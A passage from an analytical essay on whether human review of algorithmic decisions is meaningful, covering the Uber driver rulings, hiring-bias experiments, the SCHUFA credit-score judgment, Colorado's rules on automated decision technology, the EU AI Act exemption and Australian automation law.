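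The Court of Appeal rejected Uber's defence for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that they had contacted the drivers or heard their side. It concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated by barristers at Fountain Court Chambers in London. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, adds that the risk team worked from Kraków and that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a flagged driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held an interview first, which made real human intervention plausible enough.

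The ruling matters mainly because the court expected Uber to show what its reviewers had done, and a written protocol was not enough. An employer whose recruiter clicks "reject" 190 times would have the same problem.

The interview is a less convincing marker, because the person at Uber who talked to the driver could have already made up their mind. A conscientious reviewer might also study a file for an hour without calling the driver. Courts can confirm that an interview took place more easily than they can confirm that a reviewer thought about the case, so a company that wants to stay outside Article 22 might just add a short call.

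The other two cases were about how the companies' software worked. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists the processes that the court treated as automated decisions across the three rulings, including assigning rides, calculating prices and producing fraud probability scores. The court ordered the companies to hand over much of the information drivers had requested. The companies had to disclose the factors in these decisions and the general weight of each, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons, and could not use trade secrets to justify withholding everything.

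But the court also limited the right to information under Article 15 of the GDPR to solely automated decisions. On that reading, genuine human review removes both the right to learn how the software works and the right to contest its result. Metikoš objects that the article grants the right to information "at least" in solely automated cases, which leaves room for others. He also notes that Austria's data protection authority granted such a request in 2020 even though the decision was not solely automated. Software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes, and someone affected by that decision has much the same interest in an explanation. The court's reading is defensible, since the text is unclear, but it gives a company that wants to hide how its software works another reason to have a person sign off on decisions.

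In a statement reported by the trade news site TaxiPoint, Uber still maintained that its decisions "were based on human review" and said that the rulings concerned only a few drivers from 2018 to 2020. In October 2023 a district court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers the information they were due. The drivers' union ADCU reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber had supplied only more detail about the human review that the appeal court had already dismissed. The penalty was growing by €4,000 a day.

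In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber a much larger sum, €824,990,000, for automated decisions about drivers. The case began in 2020 with a complaint to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the fine concerned temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings, all with a "complete absence of human intervention". The CNIL does not mention permanent deactivations for fraud, the kind that Uber's risk team had signed off in the 2023 case. Breaking Article 22 can be very expensive, but companies can learn little from this fine about how much review is enough.

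### What reviewers do with biased advice

Even a reviewer with authority, training and time may follow the software's advice. Two recent hiring experiments had different results on how closely people do so.

Wilson and colleagues, at the University of Washington and Indiana University, recruited people in the United States through an online research platform. In each of four rounds, participants read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates for an interview. Two of the candidates were white men, two were equally qualified men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Participants who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to choose two from one group and one from the other, which revealed a preference. The first round had no AI. In the other three, participants received recommendations from a simulated AI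 that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

After exclusions, the researchers had 1,526 rounds from 528 people. Without AI, participants favoured the white candidates for well-paid jobs 49% of the time, about what chance would produce. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the other candidates. Participants also followed moderate bias very closely, favouring white candidates 75% of the time when the AI did so about 74% of the time.

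Participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor still shifted their choices a long way towards them in some conditions, including when the AI favoured only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, said in a press release quoted by HR Dive that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". Participants resisted only slightly even when the bias was obvious.

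The participants were not professional recruiters, though many had a little hiring experience, which made no significant difference. A more serious limitation is that the four suitable candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the tool's suggestion, and they were paid the same whatever they chose. The experiment therefore shows how easily a biased tool can sway a choice between closely matched candidates, but not that people would follow it in choosing a clearly worse one.

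The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals and found much weaker deference in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers and play a game that measured whether they repaid a loan. The researchers then used the results to train AI models to predict how "applicants" would perform. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models left out both attributes.

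In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between 12 pairs of these applicants. A third worked without AI, a third had a fair AI and a third had a generic one, and the researchers told them which. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI.

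They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. The researchers' colleagues at the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

The tasks may explain why the two groups deferred to the software to different degrees. The professionals had applicants who visibly differed, money at stake and preferences that the researchers had just asked them to state, whereas the American participants had four similar résumés and little time. It matters more for the law that neither group reliably separated biased advice from sound advice. The professionals' results also show that a reviewer can disagree with the software constantly and still pass on its bias.

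Older cases show how cursory review can become when an organisation has thousands of files to process. ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, using software that flagged mismatches between treatments and diagnoses. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too little time to weigh evidence. Cigna answered that the process sped up routine payments and did not deny anyone care, because it took place after treatment.

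In Poland, job centres used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change a profile. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in 0.58% of cases.

### Why override rates mislead

Poland's 0.58% override rate suggests that the clerks were rubber-stamping, but proving it would require knowing how often the software was wrong.

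Suppose a tool makes 1,000 decisions and reviewers overturn 20, an override rate of 2%. If the tool errs in 10% of cases, 100 decisions are wrong, so the reviewers have corrected at most a fifth of the errors and at least 80 people still get the wrong result. If the tool errs in 2% of cases, only 20 decisions are wrong, and the reviewers may have caught them all.

Those are the best cases, because reviewers also overturn decisions that were right. The table allows for this, assuming yes-or-no decisions.

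| Tool's error rate | Overrides that are right | Errors caught | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All 20 | 20 of 100 | 80 |
| 10% | 10 of 20 | 10 of 100 | 100 |
| 10% | None | 0 of 100 | 120 |
| 2% | All 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| 2% | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 20 |
| 2% | None | 0 of 20 | 40 |

If *e* is the tool's error rate, *r* the override rate and *p* the share of overrides that are right, then reviewers catch *rp/e* of the errors, and the error rate after review is *e + r(1 − 2p)*. Review therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right, and below that point a higher override rate means more errors. The European professionals were probably below that point, at least when judged by their pay, since they often departed from the AI and most would have earned more by following it.

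An organisation that wants to look diligent could also set its reviewers a quota of overrides. The reviewers would meet it most easily by reversing borderline cases, whether or not the software was wrong about them.

The most direct further way to tell good review from bad is to have other people decide a random sample of cases, including ones the reviewers approved, without seeing the software's output. In a sample of 300, a tool that errs 10% of the time should produce about 30 mistakes and one that errs 2% of the time about six, so even a modest audit would usually be enough to tell them apart. The same auditors can also estimate how many of the reviewers' overrides were right.

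An organisation can also test reviewers by slipping outputs it knows to be wrong into the normal flow. If it plants 50, reviewers who catch a fifth of errors will overturn about ten, and perfect reviewers will overturn all 50. The organisation has to withdraw these cases before they affect anyone, and reviewers who know about the test may be more alert than usual. Records of time spent and files opened take less effort to collect. They can show that a reviewer did not think carefully, as at Cigna, but they cannot prove that a reviewer did.

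Hiring is harder to measure because there is often no agreed right answer. An auditor can instead give similar reviewers the same applications with different rankings, or with none, much as the researchers did in the two experiments. If the choices change whenever the ranking does, the ranking determines much of the outcome, however often reviewers override it. The ICO's warning about routine agreement fits this evidence fairly well, because the ICO does not treat agreement alone as proof. Reviewers who nearly always agree with a very accurate tool can still pass if they can show they assessed its outputs.

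### When human review helps

Human review can still be useful. Software works from the data it has, but a person can notice that the data are wrong or ask about something missing from them. The Berlin research institute HIIG studied how people and software work together on lending and found human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. Even when review does not improve accuracy, it gives the person affected somebody to talk to and somebody to hold responsible.

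Human review improves accuracy only under fairly demanding conditions. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to produce gains where people alone outperformed the AI, and losses where the AI alone was better. A reviewer is therefore most useful on cases that the software handles badly, and there may be fewer of those as tools improve. Sending every case to the same hurried employee makes poor use of that person's judgement.

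The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed likewise thought they were better than AI at judging an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. The researchers suggest reserving overrides for factors that only a person can judge and checking the overrides for bias. These ideas are sensible, but the experiment did not test them.

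As a possible countermeasure, Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a five-minute test of their unconscious associations between race and status before they saw any résumés. These participants seemed to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job about 13% more often, although the individual comparisons were not statistically significant. Even if the effect is real, it is small compared with the effect of the AI's recommendations.

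The evidence supports some parts of the legal tests more than others. Authority to change a decision is necessary, but it does not help a reviewer recognise a mistake. California's "other relevant information" and Colorado's "primary evidence" requirements come closer to what seems to make review useful, because they require the reviewer to look at something besides the output. Uber's interview with the fourth driver at least gave the company a chance to learn something its software did not have. None of the four tests requires an organisation to tell reviewers whether their earlier decisions were right, and without that feedback, a reviewer has little chance of learning when to distrust the software.

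## When a score or recommendation counts as the decision

Uber's software flagged the drivers and Uber's staff approved the closures, so nobody doubted which company had decided. In lending, one company often calculates a score and another refuses the loan, and each can say the other made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem in SCHUFA (C-634/21), a judgment of 7 December 2023 named after Germany's main credit agency.

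### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA sells lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. It calculates the score by placing the person in a group with similar characteristics and assuming that the members will behave alike. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the case, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA also said that its customers made the decisions and that it only sent them information. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act on OQ's complaint, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the dispute to the Court of Justice.

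SCHUFA has a reasonable argument that the lender makes the decision. A credit agency lends no money, and two lenders given the same score can apply different cut-offs. The score leads to a refusal only when a lender compares it with a threshold the lender has chosen.

The Court disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation, and the calculation was plainly automated profiling. In deciding whether a score could significantly affect someone, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led to refusal of a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

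The Court then considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to give OQ an explanation under the rules on automated decisions, because it would not have made a decision. The lender might have to give one but would be unable to, because lenders generally don't know how the agency arrives at its scores. To avoid this gap in protection, the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

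The ruling brought credit scoring of this kind under Article 22, so an agency can still do it but needs one of the justifications that the article allows, such as authorising legislation. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about whether the German provision on scoring qualified as such legislation, and the Court of Justice left that court to decide.

### What "draws strongly" leaves open

The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to draw "strongly" on it. In the case before it, a low score led to refusal in "almost all cases", so the judgment leaves open whether a lender that turns down 70% of people with low scores also draws strongly on them. The finding also applied only to low scores, and a high score did not guarantee a loan. The same score may therefore amount to a decision about people at the bottom and be only one consideration for everyone else, much as the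 hiring tool decides the outcome for 190 applicants and only puts the other ten forward.

The test also makes a credit agency's duties depend on how lenders use its scores. Suppose one bank refuses everybody below a certain score, while another reviews those people's salaries and account histories and lends to a third of them. The agency has made an automated decision about the first bank's applicants but perhaps not about the second's, although it did the same calculation for both. It may not know how each bank uses the score. The agency therefore has a reason to make banks promise in their contracts not to rely too heavily on the score, whatever they do in practice.

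Even when a score meets the test, Article 22's safeguards are not well suited to the agency that produced it. The agency's employees can correct a wrong address or rerun the calculation, but they cannot grant the loan.

For the 200 job applicants, the SCHUFA judgment matters most if a vendor supplies the ranking. The recruiter relied on the ranking to reject 190 people, and each rejection was a decision not to enter into a contract, so the vendor has probably taken automated decisions about them. The careful recruiter, who reads every file alongside the ranking, is a harder case. The test under SCHUFA is how heavily the employer relies on the ranking, which is not quite the same as whether a competent person looked at the file. An employer might satisfy the 2018 guidelines on human review and still follow the ranking nearly every time, in which case the vendor could be taking automated decisions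 even though the employer was not.

The Court's wording covers contracts, but Austria's Supreme Administrative Court soon applied the reasoning to the state. The Austrian employment service had developed software to sort jobseekers by their prospects of finding work. A lower court had allowed it because counsellors would make the final decision. On 21 December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside because the lower court should have established how far the counsellors' choices would in practice depend on the software's result.

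The Court of Justice ruled on credit scores again on 27 February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result. Neither the algorithm nor a description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand either. The credit agency could instead show how much different personal data would have changed the result. If it claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give that part to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

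Such an explanation suits a credit score better than a ranking. The vendor could tell Applicant 143 that two more years of experience would have meant rank 60, but whether the applicant got an interview depended on the ten people at the top, whose data the vendor could hardly disclose. At least on the Amsterdam court's reading, the right to an explanation also covers only solely automated decisions, so it applies only when the SCHUFA test is met. An agency may not have to give an explanation if it can show that its customer did not draw strongly on the score.

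### Colorado's two draft standards

Colorado's legislators avoided the question of who decided by making their 2026 act apply whenever an output "materially influences" a decision. This means that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The privacy-law blog Byte Back (2026) pointed out that this definition does not mention the human's role. Legislators therefore left it to the attorney general's rules to settle whether careful human review takes a tool outside the act.

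In August, the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards for comment. Under Standard 1, an output is excluded only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental"; it is not enough that other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, the substantial-factor standard, an output can be excluded if other, independent information played a "significantly larger role".

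Suppose an employer gives candidates up to 70 points for an interview and work samples and up to 30 for an AI score, and hires anyone with 70 or more. A candidate who gets 52 points from the human assessment and 10 from the AI is rejected with a total of 62. The AI score is clearly more than trivial, so the trivial-factor standard covers it. Under the substantial-factor standard, the employer can argue that the score was not substantial because the human assessment carried more than twice the weight. That is true of the scoring scheme, but the AI score still made the difference for this candidate, who would have been hired with an AI score of 20.

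Under both drafts, the attorney general would presume material influence if the tool narrows the options, sets a threshold or produces something like a rank, score or recommendation, and three further conditions hold. The output must concern the individual, the decision-maker must have reviewed it (or the employer must have used it to screen what the decision-maker saw), and it must be consistent with the outcome. The employer can then try to rebut the presumption, but the drafts differ in their rules for rebuttal.

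Under the trivial-factor standard, the employer needs evidence that the judgment was independent of the output. The draft's examples are a decision-maker who recorded a view before seeing the output, never saw it, departed from it, or applied some other documented and consistent rule, such as a minimum grade. Under the substantial-factor standard, the employer need only show that a knowledgeable person with authority independently reviewed substantial other information, and that this information was consistent with the result. That person may have had the AI's ranking available throughout the review.

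The hiring example gives these results for an applicant whom the tool ranked low and the recruiter rejected.

| What the recruiter did | Trivial-factor standard | Substantial-factor standard |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the rank and never opened the file | In | In |
| Read the file with the rank in view | Probably in | Probably out |
| Read the file, recorded a rejection, then saw the rank | Out | Probably out |
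| Applied a documented rule that the job requires a licence | Out | Probably out |
| Received only ten files, because the tool held back the rest | Should be in | In |

The trivial-factor standard has a small gap in the last case. Its list of rebuttal evidence includes that the decision-maker "did not view the ADMT output", and a recruiter who received only ten files never saw the other applicants' ranks. An employer could try to argue that the tool had no influence over the applicants it hid, because the recruiter never saw its output on them. That argument should fail, because the presumption expressly covers outputs that screen what the decision-maker sees, but the draft would have been better if its wording had not encouraged the argument.

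The important disagreement is over the recruiter who sees the candidate's rank while reading the file. The hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that the trivial-factor standard handles this case better. Participants read the résumés themselves and still mostly made the choices a biased AI recommended. An employer with such reviewers could say that they had looked at substantial other information and that it was consistent with their choices, since the candidates were equally qualified. If the reviewers also had the necessary expertise, the substantial-factor standard would probably treat that AI as a trivial factor.

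Businesses object to the presumption itself. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued that it confuses correlation with causation because it applies even when a reviewer reaches the software's conclusion on independent grounds, so an accurate tool attracts more regulation than a poor one. Crenshaw also thought the presumption would weaken the incentive to pay for human review.

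On correlation, the objection is stronger than it may look. Suppose the recruiter and the tool each pick ten people out of 200 and do not agree on a single one. The recruiter has rejected 190 people, and the tool would have left out 180 of those as well. Total disagreement about whom to interview still produces agreement on about 95% of the rejections. When most people fail, consistency with the outcome is nearly automatic and says very little about influence. (The Wiesbaden court's "almost all cases" has a milder version of the same weakness, since some people with low scores would have been refused anyway.)

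But the presumption only settles who has to produce evidence, and the employer has that evidence. A rejected applicant can't know what the recruiter read or in what order. An employer that loses the argument has to provide a notice, an explanation and perhaps a review, but it isn't found to have discriminated. Employers also still have a reason to review applications properly, because they can rebut the presumption by having reviewers record their views before they see the score. This takes little effort and improves the review.

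### The rules Colorado adopted

In an interim draft of 6 October, the attorney general settled on the substantial-factor standard and accepted consistently applied cut-offs as rebuttal evidence. Crenshaw welcomed the draft but asked for the consistency condition to be removed. At the hearing on 26 October, Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained from the other side that many of the draft rules would "allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility".

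Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, that the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November but that they are not yet final. A court order in xAI's challenge to the act also suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules, so the act may not be enforceable when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The passages Staney quotes keep the presumption for any rank, score, classification or recommendation that the employer reviews before or during the decision. Most of the evidence that can rebut it comes from the substantial-factor standard, which calls for an independent review of substantial other information by someone with authority and expertise. The reviewer must now also have had "the time reasonably necessary" for the job. Evidence that the employer departed from the output can also count. It is unclear from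 these passages whether the presumption still requires the output to be consistent with the outcome, since the August draft of the trivial-factor standard included consistency in both the presumption and the rebuttal evidence.

In a hiring example in the adopted rules, a manager interviews each candidate, reviews work samples and also looks at the AI's scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager just hires the first name on a ranked list.

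On the act's wording alone, the careful recruiter looked likely to be covered, because the ranking was more than trivial. Under the adopted rules, an employer with good records can rebut the presumption that it is covered. This brings Colorado closer to California than the two statutes suggest. Colorado's rebuttal evidence is much the same as California's test of human involvement, which requires knowledge, analysis and authority, although Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different". The main differences are that Colorado presumes an employer is covered unless it proves otherwise, and that the reviewer must have had enough time.

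Some businesses wanted a broader exemption. SIFMA (2026), the American securities industry's trade association, asked the attorney general to recognise that automatically selecting cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. That would be reasonable if the person reviewed each case afresh, but a flag from the British marriage tool can lead to interviews, delays and a lasting mark on the file. Crenshaw wanted to exclude tools that apply fixed cut-offs chosen by humans, arguing that they exercise no discretion. A script that rejects anyone without a certain keyword exercises no discretion either, but it can still reject people for bad reasons.

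The proposed rules also dealt with the vendor problem, which arose because the act does not define "deploy". In the August text, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) defined it as using covered technology in a way that materially influences a consequential decision. An employer that buys a ranking and rejects people because of it therefore deploys the technology, whoever ran the software. The Attorney General also asked in the notice who should give the disclosures when a staffing agency operates the tool and deals with the applicants. The Court of Justice had moved responsibility to the company that made the score, while Colorado's definition leaves it with the company that used the score. An applicant who wants to understand a rejection needs information from both, because the maker knows how the score works and the user knows what happened to the applicant.

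### The AI Act's exemption for minor tasks

The EU's AI Act also uses the phrase "materially influence" in Article 6(3), which exempts some systems on the high-risk list. The preamble explains that a system does not materially influence a decision if it has no impact on the decision's substance, and thereby on its outcome. The exemption depends on the task the developer intends the system to perform, whereas Colorado's rules depend on what a recruiter did with an output.

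A system qualifies if its task meets any one of four conditions. For each condition, the European Commission's draft guidelines give examples of tasks that meet it and tasks that don't, though the final version could classify some of them differently.

| Condition | Can be exempt | Cannot be exempt on this ground |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for; marks exact duplicates in a visa file | Suggests next steps or assesses credibility |
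| Improves finished human work | Flags contradictions; links conclusions to the evidence for them | Proposes a substantially different solution |
| Detects patterns in past decisions | Checks completed benefit assessments for unusual deviations | Infers criteria from past decisions and proposes a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Gives an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines | Recommends a result or evaluates the case |

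For preparatory tasks, the Commission distinguishes general material from case-specific material. A tool that finds the law on disability benefits can be exempt, but not one that applies that law to a particular claimant. For pattern detection, the Commission accepts a more substantial role, because the tool may prompt someone to reopen a finished decision. That person must then carry out a "meaningful and comprehensive" review that also considers what the first decision-maker considered. Human review matters here only if another person has already decided without the tool.

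A system that meets a condition can be exempt without a separate risk assessment, even if some risks remain. But the Commission wants developers to read the conditions narrowly and in light of the general rule against material influence. Dividing a high-risk system into parts that look harmless does not make it exempt.

A system that profiles people, for instance by evaluating their performance at work, reliability or health, cannot rely on any of the four conditions. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. Rating the risk of goods at a border by their container number and route is not profiling, because it assesses a consignment rather than a person. The rule also covers people other than applicants. For example, a tool that checks a company's hiring for odd patterns profiles the recruiters if it evaluates their personal characteristics in the process.

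Very little hiring software that produces any information about a candidate can pass. The software that can pass does clerical work, such as filing applications by vacancy or converting them to another format. Employers can still use clerical tools in unexpected ways that affect people. For example, the draft allows a system that flags incomplete forms so that staff can return them to be completed, but an employer short of time might reject every flagged applicant instead. That employer would probably take on the developer's duties by giving the system a new purpose, but nobody could enforce those duties until someone noticed the new use.

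### When a summary steers the reader

Suppose the employer replaces the ranking with a language model that condenses each application from 1,000 words to 100. The recruiter reads 200 summaries and picks ten people to interview. The tool has not ranked or recommended anyone, but its summaries leave out most of what each applicant wrote, and the recruiter is unlikely to open the originals.

Both of Colorado's August drafts repeated the act's exclusion for tools that individuals use "solely" to summarise information for human review. They stated that such a tool's output cannot materially influence a decision, because only the output of ADMT can. Under that approach, nobody has to ask how much the summaries mattered. Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, reads the exclusion more narrowly, saying that a summary tool loses it by generating a score, recommendation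 or "similar inference" that materially influences the outcome.

Whether the act covers a summary tool then depends largely on what counts as an inference. The August drafts defined "other inference" as "any opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion". A tool that writes "Managed four people from 2019 to 2021" is repeating a fact from the application, but one that writes "Has limited management experience" is characterising the applicant and arguably no longer just summarising. Language models easily move from the first kind of sentence to the second, so many supposed summary tools may fall within the act. An employer could stay outside it by telling the model to stick to facts.

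Every sentence in a summary can be accurate and free of opinion, yet the summary can still harm an applicant by leaving out that they ran a department of thirty. The definition of an inference does not cover this omission because it applies only to what the tool wrote.

Some evidence suggests that a summary's selection and wording can vary with who the person is. In a 2025 study, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics took the care records of 617 people, made copies with only the gender changed, and had language models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often for men, so women with identical records could appear to need less help. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Both models are now old, and Rickman compared the summaries but did not test whether social workers would have given less care as a result. The study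 still shows that a summary can be biased without containing a recommendation, and that two tools sold for the same purpose can differ in this respect.

The AI Act's exemption is harder for a summary tool to obtain. A summary of one person's application is specific to the case, so it is not obviously the general material that the Commission regards as preparatory. In the visa example, the system is exempt only if it does not rank documents evaluatively, filter them out or hide them. When there are 200 originals, it is not very convincing for a developer to argue that a summary hides nothing because the original is one click away. If the summary comments on someone's communication skills or reliability, the tool is profiling and loses the exemption. A tool that only picks out dates, job titles and qualifications has the best chance of escaping both laws, but its omissions are also the hardest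 to spot.

SCHUFA is less useful to the applicants when the recruiter sees summaries than when the recruiter sees a ranking. A recruiter who reads only the summaries surely draws strongly on them. But the Court inferred the score's effect from what happened to people with low scores, and a summary doesn't rate anyone high or low, so nobody can count how often the recruiter followed it. Colorado's condition that an output be consistent with the outcome is hard to apply for the same reason. An auditor could still test for influence, as with rankings, by varying the summaries that similar recruiters see.

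Colorado's adopted rules do address this danger at a later stage. When a rejected applicant asks for a human to reconsider, AI "may not assist" in the review (quoted in Staney), which seems to rule out a reviewer who reads only a machine's summary. But applicants can ask for that review only if a covered tool influenced the original decision. If the employer's only tool was a summariser that falls within the exclusion, applicants have no right to have a person read what they wrote.

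## Advice to officials, doctors and soldiers

In government, medicine and war, the law usually names the person who decides. An official has the power to grant a pension, a licensed doctor chooses the treatment and a commander approves the strike. This makes it harder to dispute who decided than in lending, where a lender and a credit agency can each claim that the other refused a loan. But it can leave the machine's advice unregulated, because rules for machines that decide may not cover machines that advise. The usual defence of this gap is that the person is trained, answers for mistakes and can ignore the advice. That defence is weaker where the person cannot check the advice, and it fails where the person is not allowed to reject it, as now happens in Australian aged care.

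### The Pintarich letter

In 2014 an Australian taxpayer, Joseph Pintarich, owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 of interest for paying late. Pintarich's accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. An officer discussed the debt with both of them and typed some details into a system that produces letters from templates. The letter offered to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included an estimate of the interest. The officer had not read the letter. Pintarich showed it to a bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In May 2016 the tax office waived only a very small part of the interest.

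Pintarich argued that the tax office had already agreed to waive most of the interest and could not decide again. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia rejected this argument by two to one. The majority accepted that the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt, but held that a decision to waive interest requires "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation" of it. The officer wrongly believed that only someone more senior could waive so much and had reached no conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision to waive it.

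Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought a court should ask whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. An official who dictates a letter and signs it unread is bound by what it says, and Kerr saw no difference when the mistake comes from a template. Kerr also warned that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when computers already make decisions in bulk. The majority thought such mix-ups would be rare, but Kerr doubted this. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

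The safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR apply when no human is involved in a decision. On the majority's reasoning in Pintarich, the lack of human involvement can mean that there is no decision at all, so the citizen has nothing to rely on.

There is a fair case for the ruling. Parliament gave the power to waive interest to particular officials, who must first be satisfied of certain things, and a misprint does not mean that any official was satisfied. Agencies also send very many template letters, and it would be odd if each error could commit public money. Pintarich might have done better by arguing that the letter created a contract, or that the office could not go back on a promise someone had relied on, but raised both points too late. The majority also presented its two elements as a general description that might not suit every issue. Even so, the ruling left a problem for agencies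 that wanted to automate decisions, because a program has no mental process for a court to find.

### Computer decisions in Australian law

Parliament usually legislates that a computer's output counts as an official's decision. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the University of Technology Sydney, cite a count of 46 such provisions by 2024, many without any safeguards. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), for agencies that commission federal bills, now requires a law of this kind to identify, by title, someone who is ultimately responsible. The note's definition of automated decision-making includes recommending a decision or summarising a file for an official, but the note requires express legal authority only where the system makes the decision.

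The most ambitious provision yet concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent disabilities. The *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026) is dated 20 August. Its automation provisions were due to start seven days after signature, according to People with Disability Australia's *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next*.

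The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme can arrange for a program to take administrative action, even where this involves exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a "state of mind". The law then treats the action as the chief executive's own. This deals with the difficulty in Pintarich, because the chief executive counts as having made up their mind even if nobody did. People keep whatever rights of review they would have had against a human decision.

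The "state of mind" is a decision tree. Before automating a judgement, the chief executive must publish an instrument that lists circumstances a computer can establish objectively and the outcome that always follows from each. A case that fits none of them goes to a person. In the department's example, the program could approve a claim for cheap, routine equipment that is on an approved list and consistent with the claimant's plan.

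Where the law already requires a notice of the outcome, the notice must disclose that a program produced that outcome. An amendment described in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) also requires the chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they begin. The Senate amended the bill again in August, but the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists no further changes to automation.

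The department's memorandum says the agency generally needs no authorisation when a program only assists an official, for instance by "recommending an outcome". But it also says that some authorised programs are expected to recommend outcomes, because the definition of administrative action includes part of a decision. The agency therefore seems able to run the same recommending tool either under a formal arrangement, which brings duties of oversight and publication, or as mere assistance. In the second case, these provisions impose no such duties, even if officials accept every recommendation.

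Brennan and colleagues object to the wider design. They believe express authority to automate discretion is unprecedented in Australian law, and point out that nothing in the bill requires staff to oversee individual cases. The chief executive alone can replace a program's decision with a better one and cannot delegate that power, so an official who notices a mistake may be unable to correct it. The decision tree partly addresses this criticism because it should confine the program to simple cases. But how simple they are depends on the instrument, which the chief executive writes and Parliament cannot disallow.

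### Assessors who cannot overrule the tool

Some Australian systems keep a person in the process but remove their power over the result. Since November 2025, the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much government-funded home care an older person can get. An assessor carries out the assessment but cannot override the tool's classification (Liao, *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*). The government has since added a way to escalate disputed cases.

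The planned assessment for the disability scheme had a similar structure when Brennan and colleagues described it in May. Staff would interview the person using a questionnaire called I-CAN, and software would turn the answers into a budget. Staff could not change the budget, but they could ask for a new assessment with different inputs. A spokesperson for the agency had described I-CAN as "not an automated system" because trained assessors would conduct the assessments. Brennan and colleagues reply that human involvement makes a system less automated only if the human has real power over the outcome. Under that test, which is close to the European guidelines' requirement of authority to change the decision, both tools make decisions.

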